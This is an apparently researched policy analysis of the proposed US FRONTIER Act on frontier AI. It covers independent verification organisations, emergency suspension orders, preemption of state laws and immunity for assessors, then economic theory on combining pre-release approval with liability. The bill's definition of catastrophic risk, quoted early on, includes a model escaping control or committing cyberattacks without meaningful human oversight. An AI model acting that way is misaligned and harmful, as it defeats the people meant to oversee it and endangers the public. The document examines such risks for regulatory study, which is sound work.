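While California's legislators were removing the judgment about acceptable risk from SB 813, a federal bill included one. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the largest AI developers hire a licensed IVO to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk far enough. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors, including Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

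The bill would require any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. The auditor would check only whether the company had followed its framework. An IVO would judge the framework itself only at companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with $4 billion in revenue could therefore release a dangerous model without any outsider deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

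### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

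Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" when its safeguards ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. The bill sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk and doesn't explain how to compare lives with money or whose benefits count. Whose benefits count matters because IVOs would also assess models that a developer uses only internally, and much of the benefit from those models might go to the company and its investors.

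A very useful model could pass this test even if its developer neglected cheap safeguards. In the chemical plant example, a one in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster is an expected loss of $1 million a year. If a model carried that risk and its users gained $500 million a year, the benefits would outweigh the risk by 500 to one, even without the $100,000 monitoring tool. They would still outweigh it if the chance of disaster were one in ten. Geistfeld's formula would require the tool because it weighs each precaution separately, whereas the bill's definition compares the model's total benefits with its total risk.

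An IVO could be stricter than this. The bill only requires it to take the probability and size of the benefits and risks "into consideration", so it could give large disasters extra weight, as the Dutch nuclear regulator does. But another IVO could multiply the figures as above.

The bill partly settles whether a developer can excuse its own risk by pointing to its rivals. Information does not count towards catastrophic risk if anyone can find it in a source other than an AI model of this kind, so a developer could not defend a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. However, the definition covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer would probably argue that a rival's public model makes it available.

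### Who makes the judgment?

The developer would first choose its own thresholds. Its framework would have to identify the "risk thresholds" it uses to decide whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, so these are in effect capability thresholds. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The Under Secretary could perhaps use these requirements to set stricter thresholds, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

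An IVO then judges whether the framework and the developer's monitoring and safeguards achieve an acceptable level of mitigation. To get a licence, an IVO must submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrective action and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation.

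That finding is the closest the government would come to approving a level of risk. Officials would approve an IVO's method for weighing benefits against catastrophe, but not its result for any particular model. Two IVOs with different methods could both hold licences, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models that the IVO verified turn out not to achieve acceptable levels of risk. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act. This gives IVOs a good reason to put their recommendations in writing.

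### One assessment cycle

Suppose an IVO delivers its report to both the developer and the Under Secretary on 1 March, and everyone uses the full time allowed. The report lists any weaknesses and the corrective actions the IVO recommends. By 15 March the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do in response. The IVO then has until 22 March to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.

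By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary that opinion, along with its framework and a summary of the findings. It must also publish the report by then, but can remove trade secrets and security details. The next report is due by 1 September, because an IVO must report at least every six months.

New information can start a shorter cycle. If the IVO concludes on 1 May that its favourable finding is no longer valid, it has until 8 May to submit a supplemental report. The developer must reply by 15 May, the IVO must give another opinion by 22 May, and the Under Secretary must receive both by 29 May. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time.

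A developer that skips one of these steps, or misrepresents what it has done, faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But no clause expressly requires the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. If the IVO recommended the monitoring tool and the developer refused, the IVO could give an unfavourable opinion, but the developer could keep selling the model. Commerce might be able to close this gap, because its regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action".

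The public would also see less than officials. The developer would have to publish the regular reports, but not the IVO's opinion on its response or any supplemental reports. A favourable report from March could therefore remain on the developer's website after the IVO had withdrawn the finding in May. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the supplemental reports, but journalists could not get them from Commerce through freedom of information requests, because the bill exempts assessment material.

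### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" in a model with inadequate safeguards must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order under the FRONTIER Act takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, whereas Anthropic's draft would make the department go to a judge first.

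The first order is provisional. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires within 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer cannot go to court until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds, and the judge can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defies an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

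The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Catastrophic risk already means a foreseeable chance of disaster, so a court could read this as covering any model that poses such a chance today, even if the disaster is years away. Or it could require the disaster to be close. The Secretary does not have to weigh the model's benefits, so a favourable IVO opinion would not prevent an order.

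These orders would be the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. For example, the FTC could not use its consumer protection powers to stop a model on the ground that it might help someone release a virus next week, though it could still act against a developer for deceiving its customers. The clause protects developers from improvised bans, but it makes the public's safety in an emergency depend on one cabinet member. If the danger is serious but not imminent, the bill gives nobody the power to stop the model, even if the IVO has found the risk unacceptable.

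### Immunity for the assessor

The bill's immunity protects IVOs rather than developers, which makes it very different from the protection California first offered. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO under federal or state law over a catastrophic risk that materialised in a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury.

The exception for wilful misconduct is narrow. The bill borrows its definition from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A claimant has to show that the IVO intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification and disregarded an obvious risk that made the harm highly likely to outweigh the benefit. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. An IVO that followed the bill and the Under Secretary's rules cannot be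 guilty of wilful misconduct. Claimants cannot demand an IVO's internal documents until it has had a chance to ask the judge to dismiss the case.

Suppose the chemical plant fire seriously injured 60 people and the IVO had carelessly overlooked the model's hacking abilities. The residents could not sue the IVO for negligence, and the plant's owner could not sue it for anything, because the exception does not cover property damage. If the fire had injured only 20 people and caused $900 million in damage, the immunity would probably not apply. As with Illinois's SB 3444, the immunity would cover only very large harms.

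There is a reasonable case for some protection, because an IVO is likely to be much smaller than the developer and one claim from a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt it. Without immunity, few firms might apply for a licence. But if IVOs were immune, the main penalty for a careless assessment would be the possible loss of their licence, and victims would have nobody else to sue if the developer could not pay.

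### What would remain of state law?

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. According to Trahan's office, the targets include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

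The text is less clear than the summary. The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the bill passes, in which case existing laws would still apply. It could also mean obligations beyond the federal ones. The bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which favours the second reading. Judges would start from the statute's words rather than its sponsors' intentions, as Justice Stevens did in Riegel.

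States would keep more power over the level of risk than over information about it. The clause would not expressly block a state law that banned the release of any model with more than a one in a million yearly chance of disaster, because that law would not concern disclosure, audits or incident reports. But the state could not require developers to publish or submit the evidence needed to enforce the limit, and developers would also argue that the limit conflicted with Congress's plan. Whistleblower protections, which California and Illinois already have, fall outside the three areas and should survive.

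The bill expressly preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, including negligence and product liability law. It also preserves state rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting children, and rules on states' own purchases. It has no clause limiting developers' liability for injuries, so the residents in the chemical plant example could still argue that the developer should have installed the monitoring tool.

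A claim that the developer should have warned people would be harder. The first of the three areas includes telling any person about the results of safety tests, and a developer would cite Riegel and Durnell to argue that a duty to warn imposed by a jury counts as a state requirement. The claimant would answer that the duty to warn applies to every manufacturer and that Congress preserved such duties. The claimant should win that argument, though a sentence in the bill expressly preserving injury claims would remove the doubt.

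States could probably also increase developers' liability. The clause protecting general laws would not cover a law making AI developers strictly liable for catastrophes, because that law would target them specifically. But Section 9 would not block it, because it would not require any disclosure, audit or report.

### A favourable opinion at trial

The bill also contains no rule on how courts should treat an IVO's opinion, so in most states the opinion would only be evidence of care. A jury might well be impressed that a federally licensed expert with full access to the company's records had found its safeguards adequate.

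The opinion should still count for less than an agency's approval. No official would have examined the model, so a court would have little reason to defer to the opinion as it might to a careful FDA decision. The IVO would also have found only that the model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, while the jury would be deciding whether the $100,000 tool was worth buying. The opinion would be much stronger evidence if the IVO had considered that tool and explained why the developer did not need it.

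An unfavourable opinion could be very damaging to a developer in a lawsuit. Developers and IVOs must keep their assessment reports and supporting material for at least five years, and the freedom of information exemption would not prevent claimants from obtaining them during a lawsuit. A developer that had rejected the IVO's advice in writing would find it very hard to convince a jury that it had been careful, and might face punitive damages.

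The bill requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which would give claimants another argument. A developer that promised to monitor for coordinated misuse and then switched the monitoring off would be breaking federal law, and in many states claimants could argue that this was negligence per se. The risk of such claims would also give developers a reason to promise less, although the Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit how much they could leave out.

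### Criticism and the November rewrite

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed some changes from an earlier draft but objected to the preemption clause. ARI's president, Brad Carson, pointed out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would take effect immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support his point. Even if Commerce issued its rules after 180 days and licensed an IVO the same day, the largest developers would have another year to hire one. The first report might not arrive until six months after that, about two years after the bill became law. Developers would not have to publish a framework during the first year.

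Carson also objected that preemption would never expire, and warned that courts might extend it to laws protecting patients and consumers. The second concern is reasonable because the section on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones, and its definition of a developer includes companies that build small models. A state might be unable to require the maker of a diagnostic tool to report failures to the state's health department.

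His other main objection was that developers would perform the cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a dangerous model. He is right that developers would make the release decision, but an IVO would also judge the largest developers. ARI credited the sponsors for the power to halt a model but complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The bill's supporters mostly defended its general approach. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying it would protect Americans and give developers "clear rules of the road". Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, added that not every developer should face the same regulation. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said large developers and safety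 advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. These are good reasons for one national law, but they do not explain why state laws should lapse before the federal assessments begin.

Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she released an outline that would change the preemption clause so that the federal law overrides weaker state laws but not more protective ones. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for developers that use AI to build new AI with little human involvement. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that she may advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

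A floor would largely remove the timing problem, because strict state laws could continue while the IVO market developed. It would also weaken any argument that a developer only has to meet the federal standard. But someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which would not always be obvious. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, so the federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace its own. Fines are harder to compare, because New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per day. If a state counted a continuing violation only once, its maximum fine would be higher than the federal one for a two-day violation and lower for a ten-day one.

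### The June draft and the Senate talks

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed IVO every six months to check their compliance and whether their safeguards were adequate. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC* that IVOs would have had a liability shield and that no agency could have vetoed a release. The power to stop a model therefore first appeared in the July bill.

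The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. That would have covered a state limit on risk, which the July bill does not expressly block. But the preemption and the audit duties would both have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Trade associations such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, but *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, attacked its preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a 16 June letter in which 203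 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to challenge state measures in court.

Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that senators have discussed a different test, a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could block unsafe models, developers could challenge the decision in federal court, and states could not enforce their own laws on certain risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer had taken reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine which steps would count as reasonable.

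| Proposal | What developers would have to show | Could the government stop a model? | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| June House draft | An IVO finds their safeguards adequate | No | Laws on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | An IVO finds that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Yes, if the risk is imminent | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports, permanently (only weaker state laws under the November outline) |
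| Senate talks, September | Reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe | Yes, with details undecided | Laws on certain catastrophic risks |

A duty to take reasonable steps is closer to negligence law than the House's test is. It would probably require the $100,000 monitoring tool, no matter how useful the model was. But it could also give developers a better defence. If Commerce reviewed a developer's safeguards and accepted them as reasonable, the government would have answered almost the same question a jury would face, and a court would have more reason to defer to it than to an IVO. The state preemption clause might also matter more, because it could cover negligence suits over a biological attack. Nobody can settle these questions without the bill's text, which the negotiators had not published by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,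 2026).

The senators also disagreed about how far to go. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described their bill as the most likely vehicle for action in 2026 but expected the disagreement to make its path difficult. President Trump said on 14 September that existing law gave the government adequate tools, which suggested that he might not sign a new one. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

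## Does economic theory support combining advance approval with later liability?

The FRONTIER Act would add scrutiny before an AI model's release and leave most injury lawsuits in place. Economists have studied this combination since the 1980s, and their theoretical models mostly support it, as long as approval does not end liability. Advance approval can fail because regulators often lack information that companies have, and liability can fail because companies often expect to pay for only part of the harm they cause. Because these weaknesses differ, each method can make up for some of the other's failures.

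### One safeguard and three developers

In this version of the example, the government-approved model still has a one in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a $1 billion disaster, but the safeguard that would halve the risk costs $200,000 a year. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents, on average, $500,000 of harm a year. The example assumes that victims always sue and win unless the law stops them.

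A developer that can pay the full $1 billion saves $500,000 a year in expected damages by using the safeguard, so it buys it. If approval is a full defence, the same developer saves nothing and does not buy it. A developer without that defence but with only $100 million to lose doesn't buy it either, because halving the risk cuts its expected damages only from $100,000 to $50,000 a year. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. The safeguard pays for itself only if the developer has at least $400 million to lose.

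| Rule | Developer with $1 billion to lose | Developer with $100 million to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Liability only | Buys | Does not buy |
| Approval is a full defence | Does not buy | Does not buy |
| Regulator requires the safeguard, liability continues | Buys | Buys |
| Developer must insure for $1 billion, and the premium reflects its risk | Buys | Buys |

A regulator can only require safeguards it knows about. Suppose the developers' engineers invent another one, which costs $100,000 a year and halves the remaining risk, preventing $250,000 of harm. The richer developer buys it to avoid damages, even though the regulator doesn't know about it. The poorer one would save only $25,000 in damages, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

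Approving a risk level is weaker than requiring a safeguard. A limit of one in 1,000 would not require either company to buy anything, because both already meet it. Officials could lower the limit to one in 2,000, but this would help only if they could check the developers' estimates.

### Four factors

In two 1984 journal articles, the economist Steven Shavell explained when advance approval works better and when later liability does. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the working version of one of them, he identified four factors: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

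His example of a risk that suits liability is that a man cutting down a tree in his backyard might hit his neighbour's garage. The man knows more about the tree than any official could, the neighbour knows whom to blame, and the man can usually pay for the damage. Many health and environmental risks suit regulation better, because judging them may take specialist knowledge, the losses can exceed a company's assets, and a patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the workplace caused it.

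Frontier AI has features of both. Developers and governments each know things about the risk that the other doesn't. A large developer could pay for the damage from a chemical plant fire but not from a pandemic. Victims might also struggle to sue, since investigators who trace a virus to the person who made it may not learn which model, if any, advised that person.

The fourth factor favours liability, because courts act only after something goes wrong, whereas regulators must also check companies that never cause an accident. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, added that courts should therefore tend to examine a company's behaviour in more detail than regulators do. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, because there are few developers to inspect. But a court also knows which failure to examine, while an official who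 approves a model in advance must anticipate every possible failure.

### Shavell's model of joint use

The other paper, which first appeared as *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the first three factors into a mathematical model. A company spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra dollar helps less than the last. An accident would cause harm h. This amount varies between companies, and each company knows its own. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

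x + p(x)h

A company that faces only liability minimises something smaller. If q is the chance that victims sue and y is the company's assets, it considers

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

A company takes too little care whenever victims might not sue or the harm could exceed its assets. But a more dangerous company still takes more care than a less dangerous one, until the harm it could cause exceeds its assets.

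The regulator in this model does not know each company's h, so it sets one standard for all of them. The best single standard is right for a company of average danger. It makes safer companies spend too much on safety and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

If the government uses both methods, each company spends the amount the standard requires or the amount that the threat of lawsuits makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The regulator can therefore relax the standard, which saves safer companies money, while more dangerous companies still spend more than it requires because they fear damages.

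Shavell illustrates this with companies that would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. The next table gives the best standard when companies are also liable. Its last column is based on his accident formula, in which each extra dollar of care cuts the probability of an accident by about a tenth.

| Company's assets | Chance that victims sue | Better method if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Accident probability at that standard |
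|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | 1 in 1,100 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | 1 in 2,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | 1 in 5,500 |

In the first row, the best standard allows an accident probability five times as high as the best standard without liability would. This is acceptable only because nearly every company does more than the standard requires. If a legislature kept the $70 standard but made compliance a full defence, every company would spend exactly $70 on care, and by Shavell's formula the expected harm per company would rise from about $11 to about $50. The total cost of care and harm would be about $120 per company, compared with $96 under an $86.12 standard with no liability.

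The same reasoning applies to an approved AI risk level. Officials may choose a fairly lenient level because they expect courts to demand more in particular cases. If a legislature or court later prevents courts from demanding more, that level becomes too lenient. A government that wants approval to end lawsuits should approve a much stricter level from the start.

Shavell's regulator also has advantages that a real AI regulator would lack. It knows how much each dollar of care reduces the probability of an accident, can make every company comply and has no reason to favour the industry. Shavell notes that his analysis omits pressure from interest groups. The companies in his main model also know their own risks, whereas frontier AI developers do not, so the numbers in his example cannot be transferred to AI.

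Shavell relaxed this last assumption in an extension of the model, where officials know about part of the harm that companies can only guess at. For companies with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 if officials know that the danger is greater than companies think. If the danger is much smaller than companies think, no standard is needed, because companies already take more than enough care. Shavell assumes that officials cannot simply tell companies what they know, perhaps because it is too technical. With AI, the information might instead be secret. An intelligence agency that learned of a terrorist group's plans to use commercial models would have a good reason to tighten the approved limit, even if it could not explain why.

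Every company in the model has the same assets, but the economist Patrick Schmitz showed in 2000 that differences in wealth can themselves justify using both methods. In the example of the two developers above, the requirement makes the poorer one buy the known safeguard, and liability makes the richer one look for other safeguards.

### What if nobody knows what a court will require?

Companies often complain that they cannot predict what a jury will consider reasonable, and that this makes them too cautious. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson studied this uncertainty in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). In their model, a company pays for all the harm if a court finds it negligent, but must choose its precautions before it knows how much care the court will demand. Unlike Shavell, they did not rely on companies that go bankrupt or escape lawsuits.

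More care benefits this company in two ways. It reduces the expected harm, and it makes a finding of negligence less likely. But the company also knows that a court might excuse it however little it does, so it does not count the full harm. At the level of care that is best for society, the company's expected costs change with one more unit of care by

C′(1 − R) − A · q

Here C′ is the cost of that unit, R is the chance that a court finds the company negligent, A is the expected harm and q is the amount by which the extra unit lowers R. (This q is not the q in Shavell's model.) The company saves money by taking less care than it should if the result is positive, and more if it is negative.

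The outcome depends heavily on how uncertain the court's decision is. If the court could demand almost anything, one more unit of care barely changes the company's chance of losing, so q is tiny and the company takes too little care. If the company knows roughly where the line is, a little extra care makes it much safer in court, and it may take too much. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), an earlier version of the article, gave the new technology of genetic engineering as an example of great uncertainty and car accidents as an example of a risk whose legal standard is well established.

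Both mistakes are possible for an AI developer. Suppose courts are so unpredictable that a developer would lose 30% of the time without the $200,000 safeguard and 25% of the time with it. The safeguard lowers expected damages from $300,000 to $125,000. That $175,000 saving is less than the safeguard's cost, so the developer does not buy it, even though it would prevent $500,000 of harm.

Now suppose the developer has bought the safeguard and is considering a stricter system for screening users, which would cost $250,000 a year and prevent only $100,000 of further harm. Lawyers advise that juries have come to expect such a system. A developer without it would lose 60% of the time, and one with it only 5%, so buying it would cut expected damages from $300,000 to $20,000. Because that $280,000 saving exceeds the price, the developer buys the system even though it costs more than the harm it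 prevents.

Frontier AI currently looks more like the first case than the second, because courts have decided little about what a careful developer does. Uncertain liability is therefore as likely to make developers too careless as too cautious, at least until courts have decided more cases. An official requirement would correct carelessness by making the developer adopt the safeguard. Excessive caution needs a different remedy, such as the deference that Geistfeld recommends when an agency has rejected a specific safeguard.

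Kolstad and his co-authors concluded, like Shavell, that regulation should accompany negligence liability and that the regulatory standard should then be less strict than if regulation were used alone. Their mathematical argument had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed by adding what they called a mild premise.

### The best economic case for a safe harbor

Developers can find more support in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009), which focuses less on how carefully companies behave than on whether they enter a business at all. In the model, some companies are safe and need no extra precautions, while others are unsafe and should take them. Courts can see whether a company took precautions but sometimes misjudge whether it needed them. A safe company may therefore have to pay damages for leaving out a useless precaution, and this risk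 deters some safe companies from entering the business.

This loss matters if a company's product benefits society more than it benefits the company. A power plant, for example, may reduce pollution without earning anything for it. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that the government cannot subsidise such companies. It can instead have a regulator classify them in advance and protect the ones it judges safe.

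Compliance should fully protect companies from liability if the regulator never classifies an unsafe company as safe, or if even an unsafe company that takes no precautions does more good than harm. If the regulator sometimes makes that mistake and such a company does more harm than good, courts should award reduced damages to discourage some unsafe companies from operating. The economists suggest that full protection might suit vaccines and other drugs but not aeroplanes.

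For AI, this reasoning could justify substantial immunity. Like the FRONTIER Act's test, it weighs total benefits against total risk, so full protection could be the best policy for a very useful model even if the developer omits a precaution worth its cost. Reduced damages would not solve this problem either, because they are smaller, on average, than the cost of the precaution. An unsafe company that the regulator has wrongly approved therefore either leaves the business or continues without the precaution.

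The theory applies only if liability is keeping useful products off the market, and there is little sign of this among frontier developers, who are competing hard to release models. Schwartzstein and Shleifer also leave out companies that cannot pay damages, and officials and judges with motives of their own. These omissions matter more for AI than for most products. The benefit of their scheme also depends on a regulator that can tell safe companies from unsafe ones, which it could not do by accepting each developer's own estimate of risk.

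### Losses that no company could pay

The economic models support liability less strongly for the largest disasters. Suppose an AI model has a one in 100,000 yearly chance of contributing to a pandemic that causes $10 trillion of damage, and a $5 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an expected $50 million of harm a year. But a developer with $100 billion to lose would save only $500,000 a year in expected damages, so liability alone would not give it a financial reason to buy the safeguard.

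In Shavell's model, if companies expect to pay for a small enough fraction of the harm, regulation alone works as well as regulation combined with liability, because no company does more than the standard requires. Regulators would then have to set the standard without help from the courts.

This is a good argument for strict regulation but a poor one for immunity. In the economic model, liability for such a disaster neither helps nor hurts. Liability still deters accidents that companies can pay for. The same AI model might contribute to a $10 trillion pandemic or a $1 billion fire, and an approval that blocked lawsuits over both would remove a working deterrent against the fire just because lawsuits would not deter the pandemic.

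Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised the Illinois bill, has proposed a way to make liability work for the larger disasters too. Courts would award punitive damages after smaller accidents that nearly became much worse, and would base the amount on the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. He also wants strict liability for the most dangerous AI development, and compulsory insurance.

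The pandemic example shows how the punitive damages would work. The developer could pay only $100 billion of the $10 trillion in harm, leaving $9.9 trillion unpaid. With a one in 100,000 chance of a pandemic each year, the unpaid part of the expected harm is $99 million a year. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 1% yearly chance of causing a small outbreak that doctors contain. If courts charged the developer $9.9 billion after a small outbreak, its expected payment would also be $99 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of both kinds of outbreak would then save the developer about $50 million a year, so it would spend the $5 million.

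The proposal has two serious problems. The court would have to estimate how likely the pandemic had been, which regulators find difficult, although the court would have a real accident to study. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, so a $9.9 billion award would normally need more than $1 billion of actual harm, and a small outbreak might cause far less.

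Approval could also rule out Weil's remedy altogether if it barred punitive damages, as it does for approved drugs in some states. For catastrophic risks, this would be a large concession to AI developers even if victims were still entitled to compensation, because a bankrupt company could not pay it.

### Regulation by insurance

Compulsory insurance is another way to address developers' limited assets. If the developer with $100 million had to insure for $1 billion, its insurer would face the full expected loss of $1 million a year. An insurer that recognised the value of the $200,000 safeguard could cut the premium by up to $500,000, and the developer would buy the safeguard.

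An insurer that could not judge the safeguard would charge the same premium with or without it. The developer would then be even less careful than without insurance, because the insurer would pay the $100 million that the developer would otherwise lose. Economists call this moral hazard.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. Insurers can audit a company, refuse to cover it, charge more for risky behaviour, require it to pay part of each loss and fund safety research. But Trout cites critics who found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging those customers to avoid liability by box-checking or hiding information.

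According to Trout, insurers can improve safety most where companies have strong reasons to neglect it. Customers already punish a company whose product injures them, but much less when a disaster mainly hurts other people. Frontier AI developers are also inclined to neglect safety because they are racing for market share, their safety research benefits competitors who did not pay for it, and their founders tend to be overconfident.

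Trout doubts that a suitable insurance market will develop by itself, since ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophes. The article therefore recommends legally requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it owns alone, because the risk would then stay inside the company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not pay for the research.

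A single insurer owned by the developers could not win customers by underpricing, and each developer would have a reason to worry about the others' mistakes. But the insurer would also be judging its owners, who might agree to treat one another leniently. Insurance would not remove the problem of extreme losses either. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) notes that governments often have to back private insurers for catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, as Price-Anderson partly shows. Tran argues that this use of public money is harder to justify for AI, whose public benefit may be less clear than that of vaccines or renewable energy.

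If approval is a full defence against liability, an insurer also expects to pay nothing for an approved model, so it has no reason to inspect the developer or reward safeguards. Requiring insurance while granting immunity would leave nobody outside the government with money at stake.

If developers remain liable, insurance prices could provide a check on the approved risk estimate. Suppose officials accept a developer's estimate of a one in 1,000 annual chance of a $1 billion disaster, which implies an expected loss of $1 million a year. If insurers would not cover it for less than $5 million a year, they may think the chance is closer to one in 200. Part of the difference would be profit, overheads and a margin for uncertainty, but a gap that large would give officials a reason to ask the insurers what they had found.

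## Do companies stop reducing risk at the approved level?

In Shavell's model, a company that nobody can sue spends exactly what the safety standard requires. Critics of ratification expect the same of AI developers. They argue that once the government approves a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, no developer will pay to reduce it to one in 2,000.

Companies stop reducing risk at the approved level only if a further reduction would cost them more than they would gain. The limit itself gives them no reason to go below it, but they may have other reasons, which approval does not always remove.

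| Reason to go below the limit | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A safeguard reduces expected damages | Approval is a full defence, or federal law blocks the suit |
| Fines | A company leaves a margin in case a measurement comes out too high | Nobody measures the risk independently |
| Customers | Buyers prefer the safer product | Buyers can't compare products, or the harm falls on other people |
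| Insurers | A safer company pays a lower premium | The insurer can't judge safety or expects no claims |
| Stricter rules later | Early investment saves money when the limit falls | Companies expect the limit to stay the same |

Approval could even increase risk. Suppose a developer spends $400,000 a year on safeguards that cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. The safeguards prevent $800,000 of expected harm a year, so a developer liable for the disaster would keep them. If the government then approves a risk level of one in 1,000 and makes approval a full defence against liability, the developer can drop the safeguards, save $400,000 a year and stay within the law.

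### Paper mills that pollute less than they may

American paper mills discharge far less pollution than their permits allow. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, studied 251 large mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills released less than 40% of the organic matter, which uses up oxygen in the water as it decays, and about 30% of the suspended solids that their permits allowed. Only about 1% of mills broke a limit in a typical month.

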